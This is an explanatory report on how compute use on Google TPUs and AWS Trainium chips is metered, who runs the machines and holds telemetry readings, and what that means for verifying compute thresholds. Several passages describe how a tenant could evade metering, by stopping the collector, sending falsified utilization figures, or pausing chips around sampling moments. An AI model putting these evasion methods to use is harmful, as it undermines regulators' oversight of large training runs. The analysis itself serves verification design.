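# Metering compute on Google TPUs and AWS Trainium, where the chip's maker also runs the telemetry

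## What are TPUs and Trainium, and what would it mean to meter them?

Google designs Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and Amazon designs the Trainium family of chips. Both are accelerators, chips built to do the large matrix calculations of artificial intelligence quickly. The most familiar accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which many companies buy and install. But for years, outside users could get TPUs or Trainium chips only by renting them from the cloud business of the company that designed them.

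Metering an accelerator means measuring how much computation it performed, when, and for whom, well enough to base a bill or a rule on the result. Cloud companies have always needed some form of metering to charge their customers. Regulators and researchers have become interested in it because the amount of computation behind an AI system roughly indicates how capable it may be.

### The chips and their users

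A neural network stores what it has learned as large grids of numbers. Running the network means repeatedly multiplying those grids by other grids that represent the input. An ordinary processor doing this work spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory and writing results back. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes how the TPU avoids this with a "systolic array," in which the chip reads the data once and passes it through thousands of small arithmetic units that add up the results along the way. Developers use both TPUs and Trainium chips for training, which adjusts a model's numbers until it performs well, and for inference, in which the finished model answers users.

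Google built the first TPUs for its own needs, including voice recognition and translation, according to *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* by Vahdat (2026), its chief technologist for AI infrastructure. The chips now train and run Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and power Search, Photos and Maps. Vahdat also reports nearly 100 TPU customers, including AI laboratories, trading firms, retailers and universities. The chips work in large linked groups called pods. A pod of Ironwood, the seventh generation, holds 9,216 chips, and a cloud customer can rent part of a pod, which Google calls a slice.

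Trainium comes from Annapurna Labs, a chip designer that Amazon acquired in 2015 for around $350 million, according to ITPro's *What is AWS Trainium?*. Amazon announced the first version in late 2020 and made the third, Trainium3, generally available in December 2025. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Databricks and Uber among the customers. Amazon also runs Bedrock, its service for renting access to AI models, partly on Trainium3.

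Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a large customer of both firms. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* (2026) puts Anthropic's planned TPU capacity for 2027 at 3.5 gigawatts (the industry often measures data centers by their electricity supply). TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* mentions a 5-gigawatt deal to train and run Claude on Trainium, and Chen and Patel's *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (2026) reports that Anthropic already serves its users from Trainium2 and Trainium3. Some of the world's largest AI workloads therefore run on chips whose designer also owns the data center. However, Google has begun to place TPUs in customers' own data centers, and Amazon plans to do the same with Trainium from late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026).

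### What a meter would count

AI computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with fractional parts. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 grids of numbers by the schoolbook method takes about 2 billion FLOP, because each of the million results needs about 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 additions. FLOP/s is the rate, in operations per second. Chip makers often write this rate as "FLOPs", which is easy to mistake for an amount.

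The peak number of operations an accelerator can do per second depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 2,307 trillion FLOP/s per chip for a 16-bit format and exactly twice that for an 8-bit one. For Trainium3, Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) lists 362 quadrillion FLOP/s in 8-bit format for a system of 144 chips, or about 2.5 quadrillion per chip. A count of operations therefore needs to include the number format.

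Performance counters are circuits on a chip that tally events as they happen. Engineers use them mainly to find out why a program runs slowly. A general-purpose server processor can count hundreds of different events, according to an AWS guide to tuning software. On an accelerator, the interesting ones are operations and busy cycles. A cycle is one tick of the chip's clock. Suppose a chip ticks a billion times a second, and its counter of busy cycles reads 5 billion at first and 9 billion ten seconds later. The chip was busy for 4 billion of the 10 billion cycles that passed.

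That 40 percent is the chip's duty cycle, the fraction of time in which it was doing anything at all. Utilization is the share of the chip's peak capacity that a job used over a period. If the chip in the example ran at half its peak rate while it was busy, its utilization would be 20 percent. Google Cloud's *Monitor TPUs* defines duty cycle by time, and defines the utilization of the TensorCore (the part of a TPU that does the matrix work) as the operations performed divided by the operations the core could have performed. AWS's Trainium documentation defines a narrower measure, "model FLOPs utilization", which counts only operations that contribute to the model's mathematical result and so excludes padding, the filler that brings a grid up to the size the hardware expects. If a quarter of the operations in the example were padding, model FLOPs utilization would be 15 percent, and all three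 figures would be correct for the same chip over the same ten seconds.

Telemetry is the automatic sending of measurements from machines to whoever monitors them. On a rented TPU, a small program in the customer's virtual machine gathers the readings and forwards them to Google's monitoring service. Amazon supplies a comparable tool which, according to AWS's *Neuron Monitor User Guide*, collects measurements on the machine and writes them out as a continuous stream for other software to read. Google Cloud's *TPU Monitoring Library* gives one reading per second as the standard rate, so a single measurement produces 86,400 readings a day from one chip and nearly 800 million from an Ironwood pod. Google also uses telemetry to keep its newest training chips productive. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* lists real-time telemetry across tens of thousands of chips among the features that serve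 this purpose, alongside systems that detect faulty links and route work around them.

The chip-hour is the crudest unit and the closest to what customers are billed for. It is one accelerator allocated or running for one hour, so 100 chips rented for ten hours make 1,000 chip-hours whether or not the customer kept them busy. Google's monitoring service reports both allocation and use. "Scheduled" chips are those allocated to a working virtual machine, while "utilized" chips are the equivalent number running at full load, so 100 scheduled chips at 20 percent utilization count as 20 utilized chips.

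With these quantities anyone can estimate the total computation of a job. The method, known as compute accounting, multiplies the number of chips by the time, the peak rate and the utilization. Take a full Ironwood pod that trains a model for twenty days in 16-bit format:

9,216 chips × 1,728,000 seconds × 2.307 × 10^15 FLOP/s × utilization

At peak this comes to about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP. At the 20 percent utilization from the earlier example, it is 7.3 × 10^24. Mistaking the 40 percent duty cycle for utilization would double that to 1.5 × 10^25. If a law applied to every training run above 10^25 FLOP, this mistake would wrongly put the run over the threshold, even though the chips, dates and duty cycle reading were all correct.

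### Why an outsider would want a meter

A customer who wants to check an invoice needs little more than the chip-hours. Verifiers, meaning outsiders such as regulators, auditors or foreign governments who want to check a claim about compute use, need more. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) observes that governments depend largely on what AI companies report about themselves, and that the companies have growing incentives to obscure that information. It proposes the operators of large data centers as a second source, because developers of the most advanced systems need enormous amounts of computation, few firms can supply it, and those firms already keep records of who used what.

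Legal thresholds are the most direct reason to meter compute. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies, such as notifying a regulator. Such a rule requires that someone can tell whether a training run exceeds the threshold. The verifier needs a total for the whole run and some evidence that the work was training, since a month of answering users' questions can use as many operations as a month of training. Heim and colleagues argue that operators could establish both the type of work and the amount from information they mostly already have, without looking into a customer's code or data.

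Governments may also want to limit what certain customers can rent. A government that bars some foreign buyers from acquiring advanced chips has reason to ask whether those buyers can rent the same computing power over the internet. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, called for cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and to report when one of them trained a highly capable model. For this purpose, knowing who the customer is matters more than knowing the total computation used. A customer who splits one job across ten accounts looks like ten small customers unless the operator can link the accounts to the organization behind them.

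Metering could also support international agreements, though this use is more speculative. Heim and colleagues consider coordination between states essential because they expect strict oversight in one country to push AI development into more lenient ones. If states agreed to limit or disclose large training runs, each would want to know whether the others were complying. But a government can rarely order a foreign company to open its records, and it may suspect the company of being close to its home government. It would therefore need figures that are convincing even to someone who trusts neither the company nor that government.

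### Four roles and who fills them

At least four jobs stand between a calculation on a chip and a figure in a verifier's hands:

- The vendor designs the accelerator, and with it the counters and their definitions.
- The operator runs the machines in which the accelerators sit.
- Someone holds the readings and the records of allocation and billing.
- A developer trains AI models on the chips or runs them there. When the developer rents the accelerators from an operator, it is a tenant.

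| | Designs the chip | Operates the machine | Holds the readings | Develops the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU in an independent cloud | Nvidia | Cloud company | Cloud company; tenant for its own jobs | Tenant |
| Rented TPU | Google | Google | Google; tenant for its own jobs | Tenant |
| TPU used for Gemini | Google | Google | Google | Google |
| Rented Trainium chip | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon; tenant for its own jobs | Tenant |

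The column on readings is simplified. An operator always has billing and allocation records, but counter readings may pass through the tenant's virtual machine before reaching the operator, and the path differs between Google and Amazon.

The first row reflects Nvidia's business of selling to many operators. Chirag Dekate, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said in TechTarget that Nvidia designs for broad deployment across many clouds, while Google designs TPUs mostly for itself or other specialists to manage. A company can fit more than one row, however. Google's cloud also rents out Nvidia hardware, and for those machines Google is the operator and Nvidia is the vendor.

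In the third row, a single company fills every role. Nobody rents the chips, so there may be no invoice and no customer with a copy of the readings. Heim and colleagues anticipate this case and insist that an AI company should not escape oversight by classifying its usage as internal. The middle case is also less clear than it appears in the table, because a tenant of Google or Amazon rents from a firm that develops its own models. At Amazon, one executive, Peter DeSantis, oversees both the chips and the models, according to TechSpot. Google designed its latest TPUs in partnership with its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

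Concentrating these roles in one company makes it easier for a verifier to get answers but harder to check them. In the first row, a regulator who wants to know how much computation went into a model may have to approach three companies. Nvidia can explain what a counter measures, the cloud company knows which machines the tenant had, and the tenant knows which jobs belonged to the model. Putting the answers together takes effort, but each company's account is a partial check on the others. For Gemini, the regulator can put all these questions to Google, whose staff can match the job to the chips and the chips to the readings. If Google's answer were wrong, by accident or on purpose, no second company would hold records that could expose the error.

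When one company controls both the chip and its telemetry, a verifier can therefore get the records from a single source, but has to trust that company's account. It is still unclear whether this convenience outweighs the loss of independent witnesses, and whether evidence from the hardware itself or from outside the data center could replace them.

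## Are these chips still available only from their makers' clouds?

TPUs are no longer available only from Google's cloud. Google first delivered them to customers' own data centers in the second quarter of 2026, and two other cloud businesses plan to rent them out in 2027. Trainium is still available only in machines that Amazon runs, though Amazon plans to change that. The new arrangements change which company runs the machines, and therefore who holds the telemetry readings.

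### How Google came to sell TPUs

Google opened TPUs to its cloud customers in 2018. In late November 2025, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) of SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reported in *TPUv7* that Google had also begun offering complete TPU systems for sale. They named Anthropic as the first big buyer and Meta, OpenAI, xAI and SSI as companies Google was pursuing.

Google's executives confirmed the change over the following year, mostly on calls with investors. In April 2026 the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Google would consider selling TPUs to AI laboratories, financial firms and users of high-performance computing (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). On the July call the finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said, "We delivered to customer data centers for the first time in Q2." She did not name the customers or describe the commercial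 arrangements.

In September Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, told an investor conference that Google now makes money from TPUs in three ways. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* lists these as renting them through Google's cloud, selling systems for customers' own data centers, and selling through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. On the October call Kurian said Google was also making TPUs available to other cloud providers, including Oracle. By 9 November, when Vahdat announced Google's newest chips, the company listed deployment in customers' own data centers as one of four standard uses.

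### The chips Anthropic bought

Patel and colleagues put Anthropic's commitment at a million Ironwood chips, of which it would buy 400,000 for about $10 billion and rent 600,000 through Google's cloud for an estimated $42 billion. That is about $25,000 per purchased chip and $70,000 per rented one. The rental price is higher partly because it also covers the building, electricity and staff, which a buyer has to arrange separately.

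Patel and colleagues describe several companies' roles in deploying the purchased chips. Broadcom, through which Google procures its TPUs, would sell finished racks to Anthropic. TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, two cryptocurrency miners with large supplies of electricity, would provide the data centers. Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company, would install, cable, and test the racks, and supply technicians when Anthropic needs on-site work. Google has a financial stake in the arrangement because it promised to pay Fluidstack's rent if Fluidstack could not.

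*Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), a later account also written for SemiAnalysis, describes the sale differently. It reports that Google's cloud business sells whole TPU systems to special-purpose companies, which run data centers for customers such as Anthropic. If so, the legal owner of a "sold" TPU may be neither Google nor the AI developer. A verifier trying to learn what the chip had been doing might have to deal with an owner, a landlord, a maintenance contractor and a user, and would first have to find out which of them kept records.

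Google originally hoped that many independent clouds would host its TPUs, much as they host Nvidia's chips. According to The Information, Google discussed this with specialist AI clouds, including CoreWeave and Crusoe, but the talks mostly failed, and it turned to Fluidstack instead. CoreWeave and several of its competitors depend on Nvidia as a supplier and an investor, which gives them a reason to avoid a rival's hardware.

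### A joint venture and a rival cloud

Blackstone and Google announced their joint venture in May 2026. The company, now called Crux AI, rents out computing power, so its customers are tenants, as they would be at Google. StorageNewsletter's *Blackstone Announces Joint Venture with Google to Create New TPU Cloud* (2026) describes the company's product as a package of data center space, operations, networking and TPUs. The first 500 megawatts of capacity are due in 2027.

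Blackstone is the majority owner of Crux AI, having committed $5 billion of equity to a deal worth about $25 billion with borrowing, according to The Next Web's *Blackstone takes the majority position in Google’s new TPU cloud*. Google therefore does not formally control Crux AI, but the two companies are close. Blackstone says that Google will supply hardware, software and services, and that the venture will draw on Google's technical expertise. It also named Benjamin Treynor Sloss, a Google executive for more than two decades, to the company's leadership.

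Oracle offers a cleaner separation between the chip's maker and the company that meters its use. Hale (2026) reports in *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute'* that Oracle's cloud is due to launch TPUs in 2027. It would be the first rival cloud to offer them. Oracle does not design AI accelerators and already runs large clusters of Nvidia and AMD chips. If it runs the TPUs the same way, a company that neither designed the chip nor trained the model will have records of a tenant's chip-hours.

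### Where Meta's TPUs are

Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* (October 2026) reports that TPUs now serve AI models "in production at Meta" through a new version of SGLang, a program for running trained models. The headline suggests that Meta, too, has TPUs in its own buildings, but the quoted phrase could also describe models running on rented machines.

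The other evidence points to rented chips. Meta signed a multibillion-dollar agreement to use TPUs through Google's cloud, according to April reports cited in *AI算力需求持续火爆！Meta据称接近达成两笔大单 价值均达数百亿美元* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service 财联社 (Cailian Press). In August, Kan and colleagues also listed Meta among the companies renting from Google, and named only Anthropic as a direct buyer. An unannounced purchase is possible, but the TPUs serving Meta's models in October were most likely in Google's data centers and operated by Google.

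Meta's next deals would also be rentals. In early December 财联社 reported that Meta was close to two agreements, each worth tens of billions of dollars. One is with Google's cloud, and the other is for about 375 megawatts from Crux AI, three-quarters of what the venture plans to rent out in 2027. Faisal (2026) notes in *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* that the terms could still change. If both deals go through, neither Google nor Crux AI will have a full record of Meta's TPU use, and a verifier will have to combine their records.

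### How much Google keeps

Google still keeps most of its TPUs, either to use itself or to rent out. According to Ghoshal, Pichai said in July that Google's first priority was to meet the needs of its own AI development, and that sales would grow within that limit.

In a rough outside estimate, Kan and colleagues calculate that direct sales to Anthropic will make up more than 20 percent of all TPUs shipped between July 2026 and the end of 2027. That would leave Google with somewhat under 80 percent, including the chips it rents out, and even less after deliveries to Crux AI and other buyers.

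The first deliveries were small. Kan and colleagues estimate TPU sales of about $1.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, at roughly $35 billion per gigawatt. That is about 34 megawatts, less than a tenth of what Meta alone may rent from Crux AI. But Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, expects sales to rise from 0.3 gigawatts in the second half of 2026 to 3.2 gigawatts in 2027 and 4.2 in 2028, according to IEEE ComSoc.

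Google's own records will probably cover most TPU computation through 2027, but a growing share will run on TPUs that Google does not operate. That share will probably include a disproportionate amount of the training above a compute threshold, because the customers who can afford to buy TPUs by the hundred thousand are the most likely to train models that large.

### Trainium

Amazon has moved more slowly. Andy Jassy, its chief executive, wrote in a 2026 letter to shareholders that Amazon might sell the chips to outsiders, and in June Peter DeSantis confirmed that it was in talks to do so. TechSpot reports that direct sales will begin in late 2027, the firmest date so far. Until then, Amazon will still operate the chips, even at sites used mainly by one customer. An analyst quoted by TechTarget described an entire data center built on Trainium for Anthropic's work, but Anthropic is a tenant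 there.

Amazon can put Trainium in a customer's building without giving up control of it. Under AWS AI Factories, announced in December 2025, the customer provides the floor space and electricity, and AWS installs and runs the equipment, which can include Trainium and Nvidia chips. The arrangement appeals to governments and companies that want their data to stay on their own premises.

An AI Factory houses the chips outside Amazon's own data centers, but Amazon still manages the machines and can still collect the readings. The customer does gain some independent evidence. It can count the racks, and because it pays the electricity bill, it would notice if the equipment drew far more power than Amazon's usage figures implied.

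### Who runs the machines and who gets the readings

The table below lists the arrangements. The last column is based on who controls the machines, but a contract could widen or narrow anyone's access.

| Arrangement | Operator | Who is placed to receive the readings |
|---|---|---|
| TPU rented from Google | Google | Google; tenant for its own jobs |
| TPU bought for Anthropic's use | Anthropic or a company acting for it, with Fluidstack on site | Anthropic and its operator; Google if the contract provides for it |
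| TPU rented from Crux AI | Crux AI, with software and services from Google | Crux AI; tenant for its own jobs; Google to the extent its services require |
| TPU rented from Oracle (2027) | Presumably Oracle | Oracle; tenant for its own jobs; Google if the contract provides for it |
| Trainium rented from Amazon | Amazon | Amazon; tenant for its own jobs |
| Trainium in an AWS AI Factory | Amazon, in the customer's building | Amazon; customer for its own jobs |
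| Trainium bought outright (planned for late 2027) | Buyer or its contractor | Buyer; Amazon if the contract provides for it |

The uncertain entries all concern how much data the vendor receives after a sale. The vendor often has good reasons to ask for some. If Google has promised to replace faulty chips, for example, it needs error logs to tell a defective chip from a badly cooled one. If Google also supplies the management software, that software may send it reports unless the buyer turns them off.

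Kurian told investors that a TPU system includes system software, compilers (which translate a developer's program into instructions for the chip) and optical networking as well as the chips, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). This suggests that buyers will depend on Google for more than spare parts. A customer who depends on Google to update all of this will probably have a continuing support relationship, and some data is likely to flow through it.

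But an operator can use temperatures, memory errors and failed links to tell that a chip is in trouble without learning how many operations it performed or for which job. A developer that competes with Google's own models, as Anthropic does, has a strong reason to share this repair data but withhold metering data. Google Cloud also markets one of Google's newest chips, TPU 8tx, for "secure and confidential inference", so what an operator can see may come to depend on the chip as well as the contract.

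A regulator who wanted to know where the readings go would therefore need to check each contract for which measurements leave the building, whether the buyer can switch them off, and how long the recipient keeps them. If the contract let Google collect only fault reports, Google could not confirm or contradict Anthropic's account of a training run. Utilization data would give the regulator a second set of records, held by a company with no obvious interest in helping Anthropic understate its computation.

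### What separation changes

When outside customers could only rent TPUs, a regulator with full access to Google's records could in principle have accounted for every TPU they used. That is no longer possible now that some TPUs are sold outright. If Anthropic used all 400,000 purchased Ironwood chips for a single training run in 16-bit format, at 20 percent utilization, the run would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 15 hours, and Google's cloud would have no billing record of it.

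A sale can reduce the number of independent records of how a chip is used. When Anthropic rents a TPU, Google has allocation and billing records that Anthropic cannot alter. But if Anthropic controls the machine that holds the chip, the company training the model also holds the readings, which is the same problem a regulator faces with Gemini. Contractors such as Fluidstack may be able to confirm that the machines were running, but they work on the customer's behalf and may not be able to see the jobs.

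However, the vendor and the operator are now different companies, so their records can be compared. Google and Broadcom know how many chips they shipped, so a buyer could not easily claim to have half as many. A verifier could use the number of chips and the dates of a training run to calculate the most computation the buyer could have performed. Sales records cannot show how much of that capacity the buyer used, and they become less reliable if the buyer moves or resells the chips.

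The TPUs at Crux AI and Oracle may be the easiest to check. The chip's maker, operator and tenant are three separate companies, as they are for an Nvidia chip in an independent cloud, so the operator's bills could show that a tenant understated a training run. Oracle looks like the more independent source of evidence, because Crux AI depends on Google for its chips, its software and part of its leadership.

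Buyers can also take their own readings. A tenant sees what the cloud company's tools provide inside a rented machine, but an owner controls the whole machine and can record its power use, network traffic and job schedule. If the counters showed no activity overnight while the racks drew full power, the owner's staff could notice. It is less certain how much the owner can see inside the TPU itself. Patel and colleagues noted in 2025 that Google had excellent internal tools that it did not give to outside customers, and that its TPU compiler and runtime (the software that loads and runs programs on the chip) were not open source.

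Google has since opened more of the software. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) predicted that new tools for running programs written in PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, would become open source around October. That month, Tom's Hardware reported an open-source version of vLLM, a program for serving models, that uses these tools. Outsiders can therefore inspect more of the software that sends work to the chip. But the counters are in the chip's circuits and firmware (the low-level software built into the device), which Google designs whether it rents out the chip or sells it.

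A second copy of the readings can therefore protect against someone editing the records afterward, but it can't reveal an error that was already in the counter. Take the chip from the earlier example, which was busy 40 percent of the time, and suppose a firmware update stops counting cycles in which the chip waits for data. The same job might now show a duty cycle of 30 percent. The buyer would record that figure, and so would Google if the readings also went there, so a verifier comparing the two records would find nothing wrong.

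An owner has a better chance than a tenant of catching such a change. The owner may be able to delay the update on some machines, run the same job on both versions and compare the results, unless its support contract requires prompt updates. Now that Google sells its chips, a verifier could buy some and run the same test.

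## What do the counters report, and who can read or change the readings?

The monitoring tools for TPUs and Trainium report how busy a chip is and, in some cases, how fast it is working. Neither company's standard tools give a running total of operations. On rented chips, the software that collects the readings runs on the tenant's side, where the tenant can slow it down, redirect it or switch it off. Google and Amazon always know which chips a tenant has, but their documented readings of how hard those chips worked depend on this software.

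### How a reading leaves a TPU

A customer who rents TPUs gets one or more virtual machines with the chips attached. A virtual machine, or guest, behaves like a separate computer but is a share of a larger one. The customer controls everything inside the guest, including the operating system. Google controls everything beneath it, including the physical machine and the software that divides that machine into guests.

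Chatterjee and Nasiri, in *Stop Training Blind*, a post on a Google developer forum, describe how usage readings travel from the chip to Google. Together with Google Cloud's monitoring guide, their account gives five stages:

1. The chip's performance counters tally its activity. Google controls them and their firmware, and the tenant has no documented way to change them.
2. Software in the guest reads the chip's activity by one of two routes. Duty cycle and memory use come from libtpu, the runtime library that loads the tenant's programs onto the chip. TensorCore utilization and memory bandwidth utilization come directly from the device, over the connection between the chip and its host computer. Google writes the software for both routes, but the tenant runs it.
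3. A program called the AI Telemetry Collector gathers the readings and labels each one with the customer's project, the machine and its location. It also runs in the guest.
4. The collector sends the readings to Cloud Monitoring, which stores them in Google's global monitoring database. Google controls this stage.
5. The tenant looks at the stored readings on a dashboard.

In the second stage, libtpu supplies a duty cycle only while a job is active. The direct route works at any time, so in principle it could reveal activity that libtpu missed.

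A tenant can get readings without relying on Google's stored copy. Its programs can read the latest values from libtpu, and the collector can send a second copy to Prometheus, an open-source monitoring system. A verifier could then compare the tenant's copy with Google's, though both would contain any error the collector introduced.

### What the tenant can change

Google preinstalls the collector on its standard operating system for TPU machines, and it starts when the machine does. Chatterjee and Nasiri give a one-line command that stops it. A tenant can also replace the collector's settings, including how often it takes readings and where it sends them.

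A tenant could cut off Google's copy by accident. A tenant's own list of destinations replaces the default list, so it has to include Google's service. According to a comment in Google's sample settings, anyone who leaves out that line will lose Cloud Monitoring.

Tenants who bring their own operating system have more control over the collector. Google Cloud's *Use a custom OS image* lists it as optional and notes that the tenant can disable particular metrics. The same guide requires another Google program, the vBar agent, because the network that links TPU chips does not work without it. Google could presumably require the collector too, but the tenant has administrator rights in the guest and might still be able to alter what the collector sent.

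Most tenants have little reason to interfere with the standard metrics, which are free and help engineers find the one slow machine that is holding up thousands of others. A customer that uses its own operating system may never have installed the collector. Google could notice the missing data, because its allocation records would show allocated chips with no readings, but it could not tell from the gap alone whether those chips had been busy.

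False readings would be harder to spot than missing ones. A tenant with full control of the guest could, in principle, run a modified collector that reported 20 percent whenever the true figure was 60. Google Cloud describes the export to its monitoring service as secure, but a secure connection protects a reading only after the collector has sent it. A signature made by the chip could protect the reading before then.

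When Google trains Gemini, it controls all five stages. On a rented TPU, Google and the tenant each control some, so a verifier who uses the readings has to trust both.

### What Google can see beneath the guest

Some of Google's metrics describe the machines rather than the work. They include the number of chips allocated to healthy virtual machines, the state of each chip, and the health of each machine, which Google samples every 60 seconds. The health readings also identify the physical machine and its position in the cluster. Google needs this information to assign chips and make repairs, so it almost certainly has it even if the tenant doesn't run the collector.

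Google also logs requests to create or delete a TPU machine and who made them. In its older Cloud TPU service, a machine will not start unless the customer allows serial port logging, which records text messages from the machine for troubleshooting. Google Cloud's *Monitor Cloud TPU VMs* explains that a customer whose policy forbids this logging must override that policy. Google can therefore require some records from inside the guest, though these messages do not measure computation.

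Google owns the data center, so it can also measure the electricity a machine draws and the data it exchanges with other machines. Google's monitoring guides for customers do not describe the power readings, and they cover network traffic mainly as seen from inside the tenant's virtual machine.

The guides also leave open whether Google can read the TensorCore's activity from outside the guest virtual machine. Google designs the chip, the firmware and the machine, so it could have built a separate way to do this. The real-time telemetry that Vahdat describes suggests that Google monitors far more internally than tenants see. A regulator would have to ask Google whether that monitoring includes utilization on chips it rents to others. If it does, Google records the tenant's utilization in a way the tenant cannot switch off.

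### What the TPU metrics measure

libtpu calculates duty cycle from the cycles the chip spent running compiled programs, normally over the previous five seconds, and the tenant can change that period.

Memory bandwidth utilization is how fast data moves between the chip and its memory, as a share of the maximum rate. It does not measure arithmetic, but it can explain why duty cycle and TensorCore utilization differ. For example, a chip with a duty cycle of 95 percent, TensorCore utilization of 15 percent and memory bandwidth utilization of 90 percent is probably spending most of its time fetching data. This often happens when a language model generates an answer one word at a time.

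Google also counts active chips (those that are not idle), alongside scheduled and utilized chips. A tenant with four chips running at 90, 50, 20 and 0 percent has four scheduled chips, three active chips and 1.6 utilized chips. Google's definition of utilized chips does not specify which kind of utilization is added up, so the chip in the earlier example, with a duty cycle of 40 percent and a utilization of 20 percent, could count as either 0.4 or 0.2 of a chip.

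None of these metrics is a total number of FLOP. Google labels most of its metrics as either gauges, which give a current value, or cumulative metrics, which keep a running total. All the usage metrics above are gauges. Google does keep running totals for some other things, such as the network packets that groups of TPUs send to each other.

The difference matters when readings are missing. If the collector fails for an hour, the next packet total can still include that hour's packets. The utilization readings for that hour are lost, however, and whoever calculates the FLOP has to estimate them from the hours on either side.

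The monitoring library also includes a debugging tool, TPU-Z, which lists the program each core is running. Engineers use it to find out why a job has frozen. Each entry includes a fingerprint, a short code that identifies the program. If a verifier had regular snapshots and found the same fingerprint on thousands of chips for weeks, this would suggest a single large job. The fingerprint would not show how many operations the job had performed.

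### Two definitions of TensorCore utilization

Google publishes two definitions of its most useful metric. The monitoring guides for the current and older services both define it, as given earlier, as operations performed divided by operations possible. Google's page about the monitoring library defines it as "the percentage of operations that are part of the TensorCore operations."

The two definitions, read literally, describe different quantities. Suppose a TensorCore could perform 1,000 operations in some period but performs 100, while other parts of the chip perform 25. Utilization is then 10 percent (100 out of 1,000) under the first definition and 80 percent (100 out of 125) under the second.

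The twenty-day Ironwood run described earlier would total 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP at 10 percent, which is below a 10^25 threshold, and 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP at 80 percent, which is above it.

The second definition is probably loose wording. Google uses the same name for both figures and recommends the library's version for monitoring efficiency. Under the literal wording, a chip that did almost nothing could score 100 percent, which would make the figure useless for that purpose. A verifier could test this by running a program with a known number of matrix operations, adding long pauses, and checking whether the reading fell.

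In the first definition, Google does not specify whether it divides by Ironwood's 16-bit peak or its 8-bit peak, which is twice as high. A chip doing 1,150 trillion 8-bit operations per second runs at about 25 percent of its 8-bit peak, or about 50 percent of its 16-bit peak. Converting the percentage back into FLOP therefore requires using the same peak Google used.

### Ten microseconds in every second

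The monitoring library takes one 10-microsecond sample of the TensorCore's activity every second, and the tenant cannot change this rate. A 90-day training run produces 7.776 million samples, which together cover about 78 seconds of the run, or one part in 100,000.

The average can still be accurate, for the same reason that an opinion poll can represent a country after reaching only a tiny share of its people. The likely error depends mainly on the number of samples, not on the fraction of time they cover. For independent samples, the standard error of the average is

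standard deviation of the samples / √(number of samples)

Utilization lies between 0 and 100 percent, so its standard deviation is at most 50 percentage points. A 90-day average uses 7.776 million samples, so its standard error is at most 50 divided by the square root of 7.776 million, or about 0.018 points. The average would therefore usually fall within 0.04 points of the true figure. A one-hour average, with 3,600 samples, has a standard error of at most 0.83 points.

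This reasoning holds only if the samples are timed independently of the rhythm of the work. Training has a strong rhythm because it repeats many similar steps. In each step the chips calculate and then exchange results, and they may have to wait for each other.

Suppose each step lasts exactly one second. The TensorCore works at full speed for the first 0.6 seconds and waits for the remaining 0.4, so its true utilization is 60 percent. If the first sample falls in the working part of a step, every later sample will too, and the average will be 100 percent however many samples there are. If the first sample falls in the waiting part, the average will stay at zero.

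A small mismatch fixes this. If each step lasts 1.01 seconds, every sample falls a hundredth of a second earlier in the step than the one before. After 101 samples the library has covered the whole step evenly, and the average is close to 60 percent. Real steps also vary slightly in length, which spreads the samples further. A lasting match is therefore unlikely by chance.

Measuring more chips gives limited protection because the chips in a large training run work in time with one another. If the library sampled all of them at the same moment, they could all give the same misleading reading. A tenant might also deliberately pause the chips for one millisecond around each sample, which would make every reading zero while losing only 0.1 percent of the chips' time. The tenant would need to predict the sampling moment very precisely, and Google could make that much harder by sampling at a random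 moment within each second.

It is also unclear how many samples anyone keeps. A program that queries the library gets the latest value, which the library refreshes at most once per second, and Google Cloud does not promise to store every value. The tenant can change how often the collector takes readings, and the older TPU service samples several of its other metrics only once a minute.

If someone kept one TensorCore reading per minute, 90 days would leave 129,600 samples covering a total of 1.3 seconds of activity. The standard error would still be at most 0.14 percentage points, which is good enough for estimating a total. However, the readings would be more likely to line up with the workload's repeating steps. If each step took exactly 1.5 seconds, for example, forty would fill a minute, and every reading would catch the same point in a step. A verifier would also be less likely to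 see short bursts of work or learn exactly when a run began.

### How Trainium reports its activity

Amazon's main tool is neuron-monitor, which the tenant runs in the guest. By default it reports every five seconds on all the AI programs using the chips. The reports are lost unless another program saves them. AWS supplies scripts that pass them to Prometheus or to CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service.

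On Google's standard operating system, usage readings go to Google unless the tenant stops them, whereas neuron-monitor's readings reach Amazon only if the tenant sends them. Tenants who use EKS, Amazon's service for running software in containers, can also use CloudWatch Container Insights. According to AWS's *Amazon CloudWatch Container Insights now supports Neuron UltraServers on Amazon EKS* (2025), the feature can combine readings from several machines that work together as one large server.

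The tenant chooses which measurements neuron-monitor collects and how often. The tenant can also label its programs and restrict reports to programs with certain labels, so an accurate report on a small test job could leave out a much larger job on the same machine.

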